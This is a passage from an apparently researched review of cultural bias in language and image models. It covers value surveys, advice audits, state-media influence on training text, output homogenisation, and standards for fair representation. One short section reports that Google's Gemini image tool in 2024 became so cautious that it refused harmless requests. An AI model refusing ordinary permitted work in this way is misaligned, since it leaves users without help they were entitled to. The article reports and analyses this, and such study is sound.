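Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already found similar instability in five leading models. They reversed the order of the answers to 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions, or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in the models' answers was often larger than the standard deviation between countries (0.114). Asking models to compare two job applicants' cover letters, instead of rating each one separately, also changed which cultural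 values they seemed to prefer.

The study also tested whether a few of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions can stand in for the rest. When countries were grouped by only one or two dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. A model that resembles Japan on individualism may therefore not resemble it on any other dimension. The same result appeared in the real survey data and in the models' answers, so the problem applies to generalising about cultures as well as about AI.

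Together, these studies support broad comparisons more than exact positions. GPT-4o's answers are probably more like Finland's than Jordan's, because Jordan is almost four units farther away. The method cannot show whether they are more like Finland's or Andorra's.

### Advice to people in ten countries

Because most people ask chatbots for help rather than for opinions on a survey scale, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The requests were written as if from users from ten countries, in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata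 then subtracted a benchmark for each country's values, calculated from the World Values Survey.

On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmarks. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded. The table shows averages for five of the countries, calculated from the audit's published scores.

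| Country | Advice | Benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Japanese users received much the same advice as Chinese and Mexican users. What sets Japan apart is its benchmark, and the benchmarks have a serious problem. The audit identifies its survey questions by number, but four of the five numbers don't match its descriptions of them. In the questionnaire of the World Values Survey, the questions have these subjects:

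| Question | Subject according to the audit | Subject in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q45 | Divorce | Greater respect for authority |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

Only two of the ten dilemmas use the question on religion, so the other eight may have the wrong benchmark. The numbers could be wrong only in the write-up, but the scores suggest that the error goes further. On "authority", China has the most collectivist score possible and Mexico the most individualist. These scores would make more sense for confidence in the government.

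The scaling makes Japan's result even harder to interpret. Japan's benchmark is 5.00, the maximum score, for four of the ten dilemmas, so on those four the models' advice could only match the benchmark or appear too collectivist. The audit therefore does not establish that AI systems treat Japanese people as more group-minded than they are.

The scores for the advice don't depend on the benchmarks. They were mostly on the individualist side of the scale, and lower for users who said they were from India (about 3.0) than for an English request that named no country (4.2). This is reasonable evidence that the three models favour personal choice in family dilemmas and adjust their advice for some users. However, the evidence comes from ten dilemmas and two AI judges, whose scores correlated only moderately (0.575). The judges also knew each user's country, so their stereotypes could have affected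 the scores.

### Why models so often choose Japan

Japan also stands out in a test of cultural defaults. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 open questions, such as "What traditional dances exist?", and translated them into 24 languages. They named no place in the questions and told eight models to choose one. Another model then identified the countries in each answer, with 98% accuracy in a check of 264 answers.

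Language had the strongest effect. Countries where the language of the question is official made up from 43% of mentions (Command-R) to 78% (GPT-4o-mini). Among other countries, five models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini mentioned both equally. When the questions were in English, the models mentioned Japan almost as often as all the English-speaking countries combined.

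Japan's overall lead is partly due to how mentions were counted. Mentions of the United States in answers to English questions don't count as foreign, but mentions of Japan do, and English produced more mentions of Japan than any other language. In the 22 languages where both countries are foreign, Japan has 10,368 mentions in the published counts and the United States has 8,782. Each country led in eleven of those languages. Models do mention Japan remarkably often, but "obsessed" describes them much better in some languages than in others.

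Results also varied by subject, with Japan behind other countries on politics and history, and the United States ahead on geography and the economy. A model can also favour a country as an example without reflecting its values. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, chose the United States and Japan more often than other foreign countries, but Nguyen and Ahmad placed it far out on the self-expression side of their map, in a different position from GPT-4o.

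Other tests of defaults give different results. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared six models with people. When asked to pick a successful country and write about it, 47% of people chose one in Asia, while the models did so 57% to 100% of the time. But when asked to name ten Olympic swimmers, people named more Asian swimmers than any model did. A model can therefore overrepresent a region relative to people on one task and underrepresent it on another.

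*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* tested which country a model assumes by default by measuring how often its answers changed when the user added "I am from [country]". If naming a country changes few answers, the model may already have been answering as if the user were from there. Naming the United States never produced the fewest changes, and for Qwen-32B and Gemma-31B it produced the most. This is evidence against a simple American default, although naming a country might also change an answer by triggering a stereotype.

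Telling a model to choose a place may also produce a different default from the one it uses when the prompt doesn't mention places. *Location Not Found* (2026) asks questions whose correct answers vary by country, without telling the model to choose a place, and records which answer the model presents as correct.

### Whether a national average can stand for a culture

Most of these tests treat a country as a culture and its average answer as the culture's view, but that average may describe almost nobody. If a country is split evenly between two opposite positions, a model at the midpoint would match the average while agreeing with none of its people. Countries also contain several cultures, and languages such as Arabic and Spanish are spoken in many countries.

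Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, show that a national average can hide large differences in values within a country. They sorted about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey into five types according to their values. The largest type, curious and independent, made up 37% of people, and the smallest, which combined a taste for novelty with a desire for power, made up about 10%. Countries differed mainly in their proportions of each type. On this account, a model that moved from one country's average to another's would be shifting to a different mix of types, not adopting values that everyone there shares.

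Models can make the same simplification when they imitate people. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared models' answers with the European Social Survey and found that the models relied on assumptions about a country instead of reproducing the attitudes of individuals in it. Such a model could match national averages and still misrepresent people who differ from them, such as a secular Pole or a religious Swede.

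National averages are still useful for rough comparisons between countries. If a model's answers are four units from Jordan's average and a fifth of a unit from Finland's, they probably suit a smaller share of Jordanians than of Finns. To show whom the model represents within Jordan, researchers would need the full distribution of Jordanians' answers, and separate results by age, religion, region and language.

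### Whether a model that answers a survey has values

Zhang and colleagues argue that models do have values, which they define as a stable structure of preferences that appears across many contexts. They gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries covering 625 scenarios. Individual answers varied, but in the more advanced models they clustered around a stable centre outside the range of human populations. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

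This result can be consistent with GPT-4o's position next to Finland because the two studies measured different things. Tao and colleagues compared single points on two axes, while Zhang and colleagues compared whole distributions across ten kinds of value, including power, tradition and benevolence. Two positions can coincide on two axes and still be far apart when other dimensions are included. The models' answers also varied less than people's do, but this explains little of the distance, since about 92% of the squared distance came from differences in average position.

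Khan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such preferences exist independently of how the questions are asked. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues made GPT-4o choose on a four-point scale with no middle option, it also seemed to prefer people from some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. The apparent ranking came from a question that didn't allow the model to treat the lives as equal.

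Even stable answers wouldn't show that a survey measures what it is meant to. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms gives consistent readings, but it doesn't measure anyone's weight. Nguyen and Ahmad distinguish reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which means measuring the right thing. With people, researchers can check validity by comparing answers with behaviour. Tao and colleagues note that human answers to value surveys do correlate with what people do, but they warn against assuming the same of models.

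On the Inglehart–Welzel map, Qwen's models fall on the self-expression side along with the American ones. Yet Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Chinese models prioritised "harmony" and Western models prioritised "autonomy". Different models and tasks may explain the disagreement, but the map alone would not have shown this contrast.

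Researchers can study bias without deciding whether a model has values, because advice that favours personal choice affects the user either way. They may need less testing if the model has stable values, since a good questionnaire could then predict its advice, stories and recommendations. Otherwise, they have to test each of those separately, in every language people use.

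## How cultural bias spreads through AI outputs

A culturally biased answer affects the person who asked for it, and the bias can spread to others. People may copy patterns from a model's output into their own writing, and developers may then train new models on that writing or on the output itself. This process has six steps, and the kind of evidence differs from step to step.

| Link | Main kind of evidence |
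|---|---|
| Which texts exist | Correlational, from comparisons between countries |
| Which texts developers collect | Counts in an open collection, and an experiment on what such texts do to a model |
| What post-training rewards | Correlational, plus calculations |
| What models write | Direct measurement, with disputed benchmarks |
| What people copy | Experimental |
| What enters the next training set | Only modelled, where cultures are concerned |

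### Which texts exist and which are collected

Governments influence the supply of text by censoring criticism and publishing large amounts of their own material, often for free. Independent newspapers are more likely to charge readers, and some, including the *New York Times*, are suing AI companies for using their work without payment. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that these differences skew training text towards governments that control their media, even if no government set out to influence AI. The paper tests this argument in six studies, five of them about China.

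The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl, for long overlaps with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is only 1.64% of the Chinese text but 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

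Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it. The researchers gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases that were distinctive of state media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The models had probably seen the phrases in training, but this doesn't show how much the phrases affected their other answers.

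The third study tested that effect by experiment. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its original training text, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They compared its answers to questions about China with those of the original model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

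This is the best causal evidence for any link in the chain before the user, because the versions of the model differed only in the text the researchers added. The effect also persisted after later post-training in English. Its size is harder to generalise to commercial products. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* warns that recently added documents influence a model more, and the state media text was added last in this experiment.

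The fourth and fifth studies returned to commercial models and compared answers to the same question in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, all translated into one language, without knowing which language each had originally been in. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they did so about 50% of the time. Other commercial models showed the same pattern on real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party, as judged by a language model.

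State control may not be the only reason for such a gap, because people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English even without state direction. The sixth study therefore compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to those in power when questioned in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or leaned slightly the other way. The pattern held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish in place of English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may also differ in other ways, such as how much text their people put online.

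The models in the *Nature* paper were old by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated their analyses on newer ones. Good Authority reports that the findings held, and that GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries. The rerun also showed that the method can miss bias. According to *Cross-Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, DeepSeek V4 Pro is favourable to China in both languages, so the gap between its Chinese and English answers is small. A company could also close the gap by silently translating every question into English, which would hide the influence of state media without removing it.

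Institutions other than governments probably have this kind of influence too. Waight and colleagues also examined 41 vaccination schedules and found signs that public health agencies affect models' answers in the same way. They expect the effect to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that has little other text online and few speakers elsewhere. A model's account of a small language community's history or customs could therefore come largely from one ministry or church.

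### What post-training rewards

Post-training could weaken or strengthen a bias in the training text. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models, and language models acting as judges, matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Developers use such models to guide post-training, so this guidance seems to be least reliable where different answers would suit different people.

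This could matter a great deal for cultural minorities because post-training can turn a 60–40 split among raters into nearly uniform output, as the earlier calculation showed. If the 40% came mainly from one culture, that culture's preferred style would almost disappear. But Jiang and colleagues did not compare cultures or train a model on the rewards they examined, so the evidence for this link is weaker than for any other link before the next training set.

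### How alike the answers are

Homogenisation is easier to measure in what models write. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and had each model answer each one 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs of answers by cosine similarity:

similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

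u and v are the two lists, and the length of each is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

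Whether a similarity score of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer that range only as a guide to the scale. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't fully explain their similarity. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, so neither shows whether the models' answers are less varied than people's.

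The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Answers from 25 models seemed to fall into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant image and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, so users who think to ask can avoid at least some of the default sameness.

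To connect similar answers to cultural bias, researchers have to ask whose knowledge those answers contain. Similarity alone is not cultural bias, because answers can share something that does not belong to one culture, such as a river.

### Whose knowledge the answers contain

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) put 155 topics to 27 language models, using 200 wordings for each, and split the answers into about 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning, then calculated the effective number of different claims using the entropy-based measure already described for news sources.

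GPT-5 had the most varied answers, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic. The top 40 pages from a Google search had at least 3,110, which is 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than the search, but the correct figure is about 15.7%.

Answers became more varied with newer versions in every model family except Qwen, and the biggest increases came with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Models that retrieved web pages before answering gave more varied answers than the same models without retrieval. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues suspect this is because larger models memorise more.

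These totals describe what many people would see between them if they asked about a topic in many different ways, not what one person would read. Few people open 40 search results, and a single chatbot answer might well contain more claims than the one page they would otherwise read. The score also rises with variety whether or not the claims are true, so a model could raise it by making things up.

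To find out whose knowledge the models used, the researchers matched claims to English and local-language Wikipedia articles on topics from eight countries. The models reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local ones significantly more for none. This is probably partly because the questions were in English, but it still means that English speakers who ask about another country tend to get the version already available in English. Retrieval added more variety for topics where the search results were themselves varied, and the United States was among the countries that gained most.

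### What people copy

Models' preference for English-language knowledge and their Western lean on values surveys would spread further if users adopted them. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025, first posted in September 2024) reports an experiment in which Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to write unaided and others to write with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words at a time.

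The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. It switched to Indian suggestions once a participant had typed enough Indian context. Indian participants still accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19% for Americans, and the model wrote about half of the text in the Indian participants' finished essays.

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
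|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of a program guessing the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the program, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

The result for emails is striking because a request for leave need not mention food, festivals or celebrities. With AI suggestions, the program did little better than the 55% or so it would have scored by always guessing the larger group. The suggestions removed most of the differences in style that the program could detect. They also changed how people described their own culture. Unaided essays about Diwali mentioned the goddess Lakshmi and rituals of worship, while assisted ones tended to mention lights, sweets and family gatherings.

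The Indian essays' vocabulary became more varied, matching the Americans', so homogenisation across cultures did not make them poorer in every respect. Better grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

To see how far each group moved towards the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted essays from each country with unaided essays from the other. AI moved Indians towards the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans towards the Indians' by 0.12. This suggests that AI pulls writing towards Western styles, but the two numbers are close and the researchers do not report testing the difference. Their significance tests for similarity also understate the uncertainty, because they treat 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations. The essays came from only 118 people, and each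 appeared in dozens of pairs.

Later work supports parts of the result but doesn't repeat the whole experiment. Gao and colleagues also found that Indians accepted more suggestions than Americans. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. Participants wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could use complete drafts, a direct one and an indirect one full of apologies and polite hedging.

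Without AI, Japanese participants wrote more indirectly than Americans. AI drafts shifted both groups' emails towards the drafts' style, and the shift was larger when that style was foreign to the writer (direct for Japanese participants, indirect for Americans). People therefore seem to follow a draft's style whether or not it is Western.

The size of these shifts is a poor guide to everyday use, because Sakai and colleagues deliberately chose the pairs of drafts that differed most. They found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English. So a Japanese employee who prompts in Japanese would get a draft closer to local norms than the direct one in the experiment. The Indian participants wrote in English, so they did not have this protection.

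Both experiments measured only the finished texts, so they don't show whether people's writing habits changed. Someone who accepts "lights and sweets" to finish a paid task may write about Diwali the next day just as they did before. The autocomplete experiments on political topics did find that suggestions changed what people believed, but none of these studies followed people's unaided writing over months.

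Studies of public writing could fill that gap, but they can easily mistake a change in length for a change in content. Liu had reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit, unlike liberals', became more alike after ChatGPT's release. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) retested that result by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed any real change in what people were saying but still reproduced 81% of the apparent effect. The effect disappeared when they controlled for length. A rising similarity score on a website is therefore poor evidence that AI has changed how its users write. The problem is much smaller for the Indian and American essays, which were of similar length.

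### A model of the feedback loop

The last link runs from today's output to tomorrow's training text. A simple model shows how a small bias could grow there. Let h be a culture's share of human-written text, and m the share of new text that machines write. Let a be the strength with which models reproduce the culture, so that with a at 0.6, a culture that supplies 10% of the training text gets 6% of the output. If x(t) is the culture's share of the training text for one generation of models, its share for the next is

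x(t+1) = (1 − m)h + m·a·x(t)

The first term is the contribution from people and the second is the contribution from models. The share stops changing when x(t+1) equals x(t), which happens at

x = (1 − m)h / (1 − ma)

The table follows a culture that supplies 10% of human text, with a at 0.6.

| Machine-written share of new text | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
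| 50% | 10% | 8.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 2.2% |

In the second row, the culture loses nearly four-fifths of its share even though people write about it as much as before. These numbers are illustrative. The result depends heavily on a, and the studies of model outputs don't provide a value for it. With 90% machine-written text, raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the final share from 2.2% to 5.3%.

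The model also leaves out much of what developers and users do. Developers filter their data, and if they removed half of the machine-written text in the second row, the final share would rise to 3.6%. They can also buy or commission new human text, which lowers m, or keep their old collections. Suppose each generation adds as much text as the original human collection contained, and developers discard nothing. After five generations, the culture's share would be 6.0%, compared with 2.5% if they trained only on the newest text. Keeping the old text slows the decline, but the share eventually reaches the same level as long as machines continue to write 90% of new text.

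If local models, built for the culture, wrote enough of the new text to raise the average value of a to 1, the culture's share would stay at 10%. Copying by users would lower the share, because it makes human text resemble machine text. If people took a fifth of the cultural content in their writing from models, the final share in the first row would fall from 7.1% to 6.3%.

### The case against knowledge collapse

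Some scholars fear a more general loss that they call knowledge collapse. Wright and colleagues, drawing on Andrew Peterson, describe it as people increasingly getting human knowledge through AI systems that pass on an ever narrower part of it. Experiments show that something similar can happen to the systems themselves. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models collapse when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models.

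There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen to human knowledge as a whole. The feedback model predicts a total loss only if people stop contributing text. If machines write 90% of new text, the culture's share in the model can never fall below the 1% that people still supply. Wright and colleagues also found that most newer models make more varied claims than their predecessors, the opposite of what a collapse would produce. Retrieval lets a model draw on web pages that were never in its training text. People can also use different systems, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that this variety reduces the danger.

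Some of these defences depend on the text that models retrieve or learn from. Wright and colleagues point out that retrieval would lose its advantage if machine-written pages came to dominate the web. A variety of models also helps less if they learned from the same sources, as the similar answers from different companies' models suggest they may have.

Greater variety overall would not protect every culture either. Suppose three cultures make up 80%, 10% and 10% of a model's output, and their shares change to 60%, 38% and 2% in a later version. The effective number of cultures, a measure of diversity, rises from 1.9 to 2.1, but the third culture loses four-fifths of its share.

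## What fair representation means

Representation fairness is the degree to which AI outputs represent groups and their views in line with a stated standard. If a culture's share of a model's output falls from 10% to 2%, we can judge whether 2% is unfair only after deciding what the share should be. Reasonable people use different standards, and the same output can be fair by one standard but not by another.

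### Fair compared with what

Suppose someone asks an image generator for pictures of nurses in a country where women are 50% of adults and 85% of nurses. The second figure is realistic, since The Week (2025) reports a World Health Organization estimate that women make up 85% of nurses worldwide. At least five standards could apply:

| Standard | What it requires of the pictures |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | As many men as women |
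| Shares of the population | The same mix as the country's adults |
| Shares in the role | The same mix as the country's nurses |
| Historical accuracy | For a named time and place, the kinds of people who were there |
| The group's own account | Nurses recognise the pictures as true to their lives |

If 98% of the people the model draws are women, that is 13 points above women's share of the role. It is 48 points above both an equal split and women's share of the population, because half of adults are women. Those two standards would differ for an ethnic group that makes up 10% of the country. Real models can be even more one-sided. All six tested in *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) drew every nurse as a woman.

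Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, turn such gaps into a single score. If pᵢ is a group's share of the pictures and qᵢ is its target share, then

alignment error = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)² + …

For the nurses, the error is 0.13² + 0.13² = 0.034 when measured against the shares in the role and 0.48² + 0.48² = 0.461 against equal shares. Nizam and Davis built a tool that lets users choose a target, such as equal shares, official statistics or their own proportions, and rewrites the request to match. They don't claim to know which target is right, but they want people to declare theirs so that others can check the pictures against it and dispute the choice.

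The choice affects the results of real audits. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. They compared the share of women in the pictures with both 50% and the share in the US workforce.

| Pictures | Women drawn | Women in the workforce | Gap from workforce | Gap from 50% |
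|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, SD 3 Medium | 55% | 74% | −19 | +5 |
| Pilots, SD 3 Medium | 2% | 9% | −7 | −48 |
| Hair stylists, SDXL | 31% | 92% | −61 | −19 |

Whether the newest version improved on the oldest also depends on the standard. The average distance from 50% was almost the same for SD 1.5 (28.9 points) and SD 3 Medium (29.1), but the average shortfall of women relative to the workforce fell from 27.1 points to 20.4. Each share in the table comes from 100 pictures and has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the share for teachers may be no different from an even split.

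Each standard also requires choices. Under equal shares, each group's share depends on how the categories are drawn. With the four categories White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, each group gets 25% of the pictures. If a researcher splits "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian, each of the five groups gets 20%, so people of Asian descent get 40% in total. Population shares depend on whether the population is a city, a country, the product's users or the world.

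Each group's actual share of a role is an informative benchmark, but it can make the results of past discrimination look normal. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, imagine a schoolgirl who asks for "a lawyer" six times, gets a white man every time, and concludes that lawyers don't look like her. Seeing who can be a lawyer may matter more to her than seeing a representative sample of current lawyers. A medical student, however, needs pictures that match real patients, because inaccurate ones would teach false things about who falls ill. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* compared 9,060 generated pictures of patients, covering 29 diseases, with real patient data. It found that the pictures misrepresented patients' age, sex and ethnicity and showed too many white people.

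### Being shown and being shown well

A group can appear in the right proportion and still be badly represented. If a tenth of the wedding pictures show Nigerian couples, but all of those include drums and village elders, the portrayal is still a stereotype. Text can have the same problem, as in the blander AI-assisted essays about Diwali.

Mucher and colleagues therefore measured the range of skin tones and the similarity of the pictures as well as counting people by apparent race. Of the three generators they tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo matched census figures worst overall but produced the widest range of skin tones. Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced lighter and more uniform skin tones, a difference that counting by apparent race alone would not have shown.

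Researchers have to ask the people portrayed whether a portrayal is good. In the user study *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), some participants judged pictures by their own experience. One approved of a racially mixed crowd worshipping Jesus because "that's just how it is". But members of a group often disagree. A religious leader and a secular teenager may describe the same festival very differently, so someone still has to decide whom to ask.

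### Gemini's pictures of the past

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that it also seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google then stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world might ask for a football player or someone walking a dog. The tuning did not account for requests where a range of people was clearly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

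When a user asks for pictures of dog walkers, showing a varied set of people is sensible because the request doesn't specify who they are. Google had applied the same standard to requests for German soldiers in 1943, even though the nationality and date determine much of who should be shown.

The affair led many people to see diversity and accuracy as opposites, and there is some evidence for that view. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that adding instructions about diversity made historical pictures by DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion more varied but much less accurate. But those instructions applied whatever the subject was. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested a method that takes the subject into account. Twenty of their 60 prompts left gender and race open, such as "CEO", and 40 fixed one of them, such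 as "pope" or "samurai". They scored two things:

- precision, the share of the groups shown that belong in the picture
- recall, the share of the groups that belong there that the model shows

A model that draws popes of both sexes has a precision of one half for gender, and a model that draws only male CEOs has a recall of one half. Nearly all the generators had high precision, but most had poor recall. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but drew more people who didn't fit the request. When a language model identified what the request left open and rewrote it, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored higher on both measures than Firefly or the unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5. The test was small and relied on another model to classify the faces, but it suggests that much of the conflict between precision and recall came from ignoring what the user had asked for.

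### When equal treatment is an error

Language models also make the mistake of ignoring group differences that matter when they write text. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Claude wrongly saying that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. The paper defines difference awareness as a model's ability to treat groups differently where the difference matters. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

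Their own test has 16,000 questions in eight sets. Half of the questions call for different treatment and half for equal treatment. One asks which item a shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion. The test produces two scores:

difference awareness = A / N

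contextual awareness = A / (A + E)

A is the number of questions on which the model correctly treats the groups differently, N is the number that call for different treatment, and E is the number on which the model treats the groups differently when it should not. Suppose a set has 1,000 questions that call for different treatment and 1,000 that call for equal treatment. A model that always chose equal treatment would score 0 for difference awareness. A model that picked the right group every time it should, but also picked a group on every other question, would score 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness.

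GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests, but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse. After that instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said that neither sex was.

Newer models still have this problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna gave the expected answer to between 17% and 77% of the questions that called for treating groups differently, depending on the question set. When the model first had to decide whether the difference between groups mattered, the range rose to between 42% and 90%. But on questions about affirmative action, it decided that the difference mattered in 97% of cases, although it mattered in only half, and its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%.

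Low scores are easiest to interpret on questions of law or fact. Zhang and colleagues used only the four sets that depend on values, such as whether to make a special effort to recruit Black teachers. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark those answers differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to pick the sets whose values they share. They also note that half of the sets are specific to the United States and that the others probably reflect Western norms, so a fairness test can itself be culturally biased.

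### Opinions that split 60 to 40

A model can give a typical answer every time and still misrepresent the population. Suppose 60% of people support a proposal and 40% oppose it. A model that always supports it agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that supports it in 60% of its answers agrees only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A test of how well models guess individual answers would therefore favour the first model, even though its answers imply that nobody opposes the proposal. The Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions, would be 0.4 for the first model and 0 for the second.

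How a model should represent a variety of views depends on the request. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do so.

**Overton pluralism** means presenting all reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Overton pluralism suits someone who wants advice or wants to understand a dispute. Its main danger is false balance, where a fringe view gets as much space as a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would reduce this danger, though Sorensen and colleagues note that models struggle to do so.

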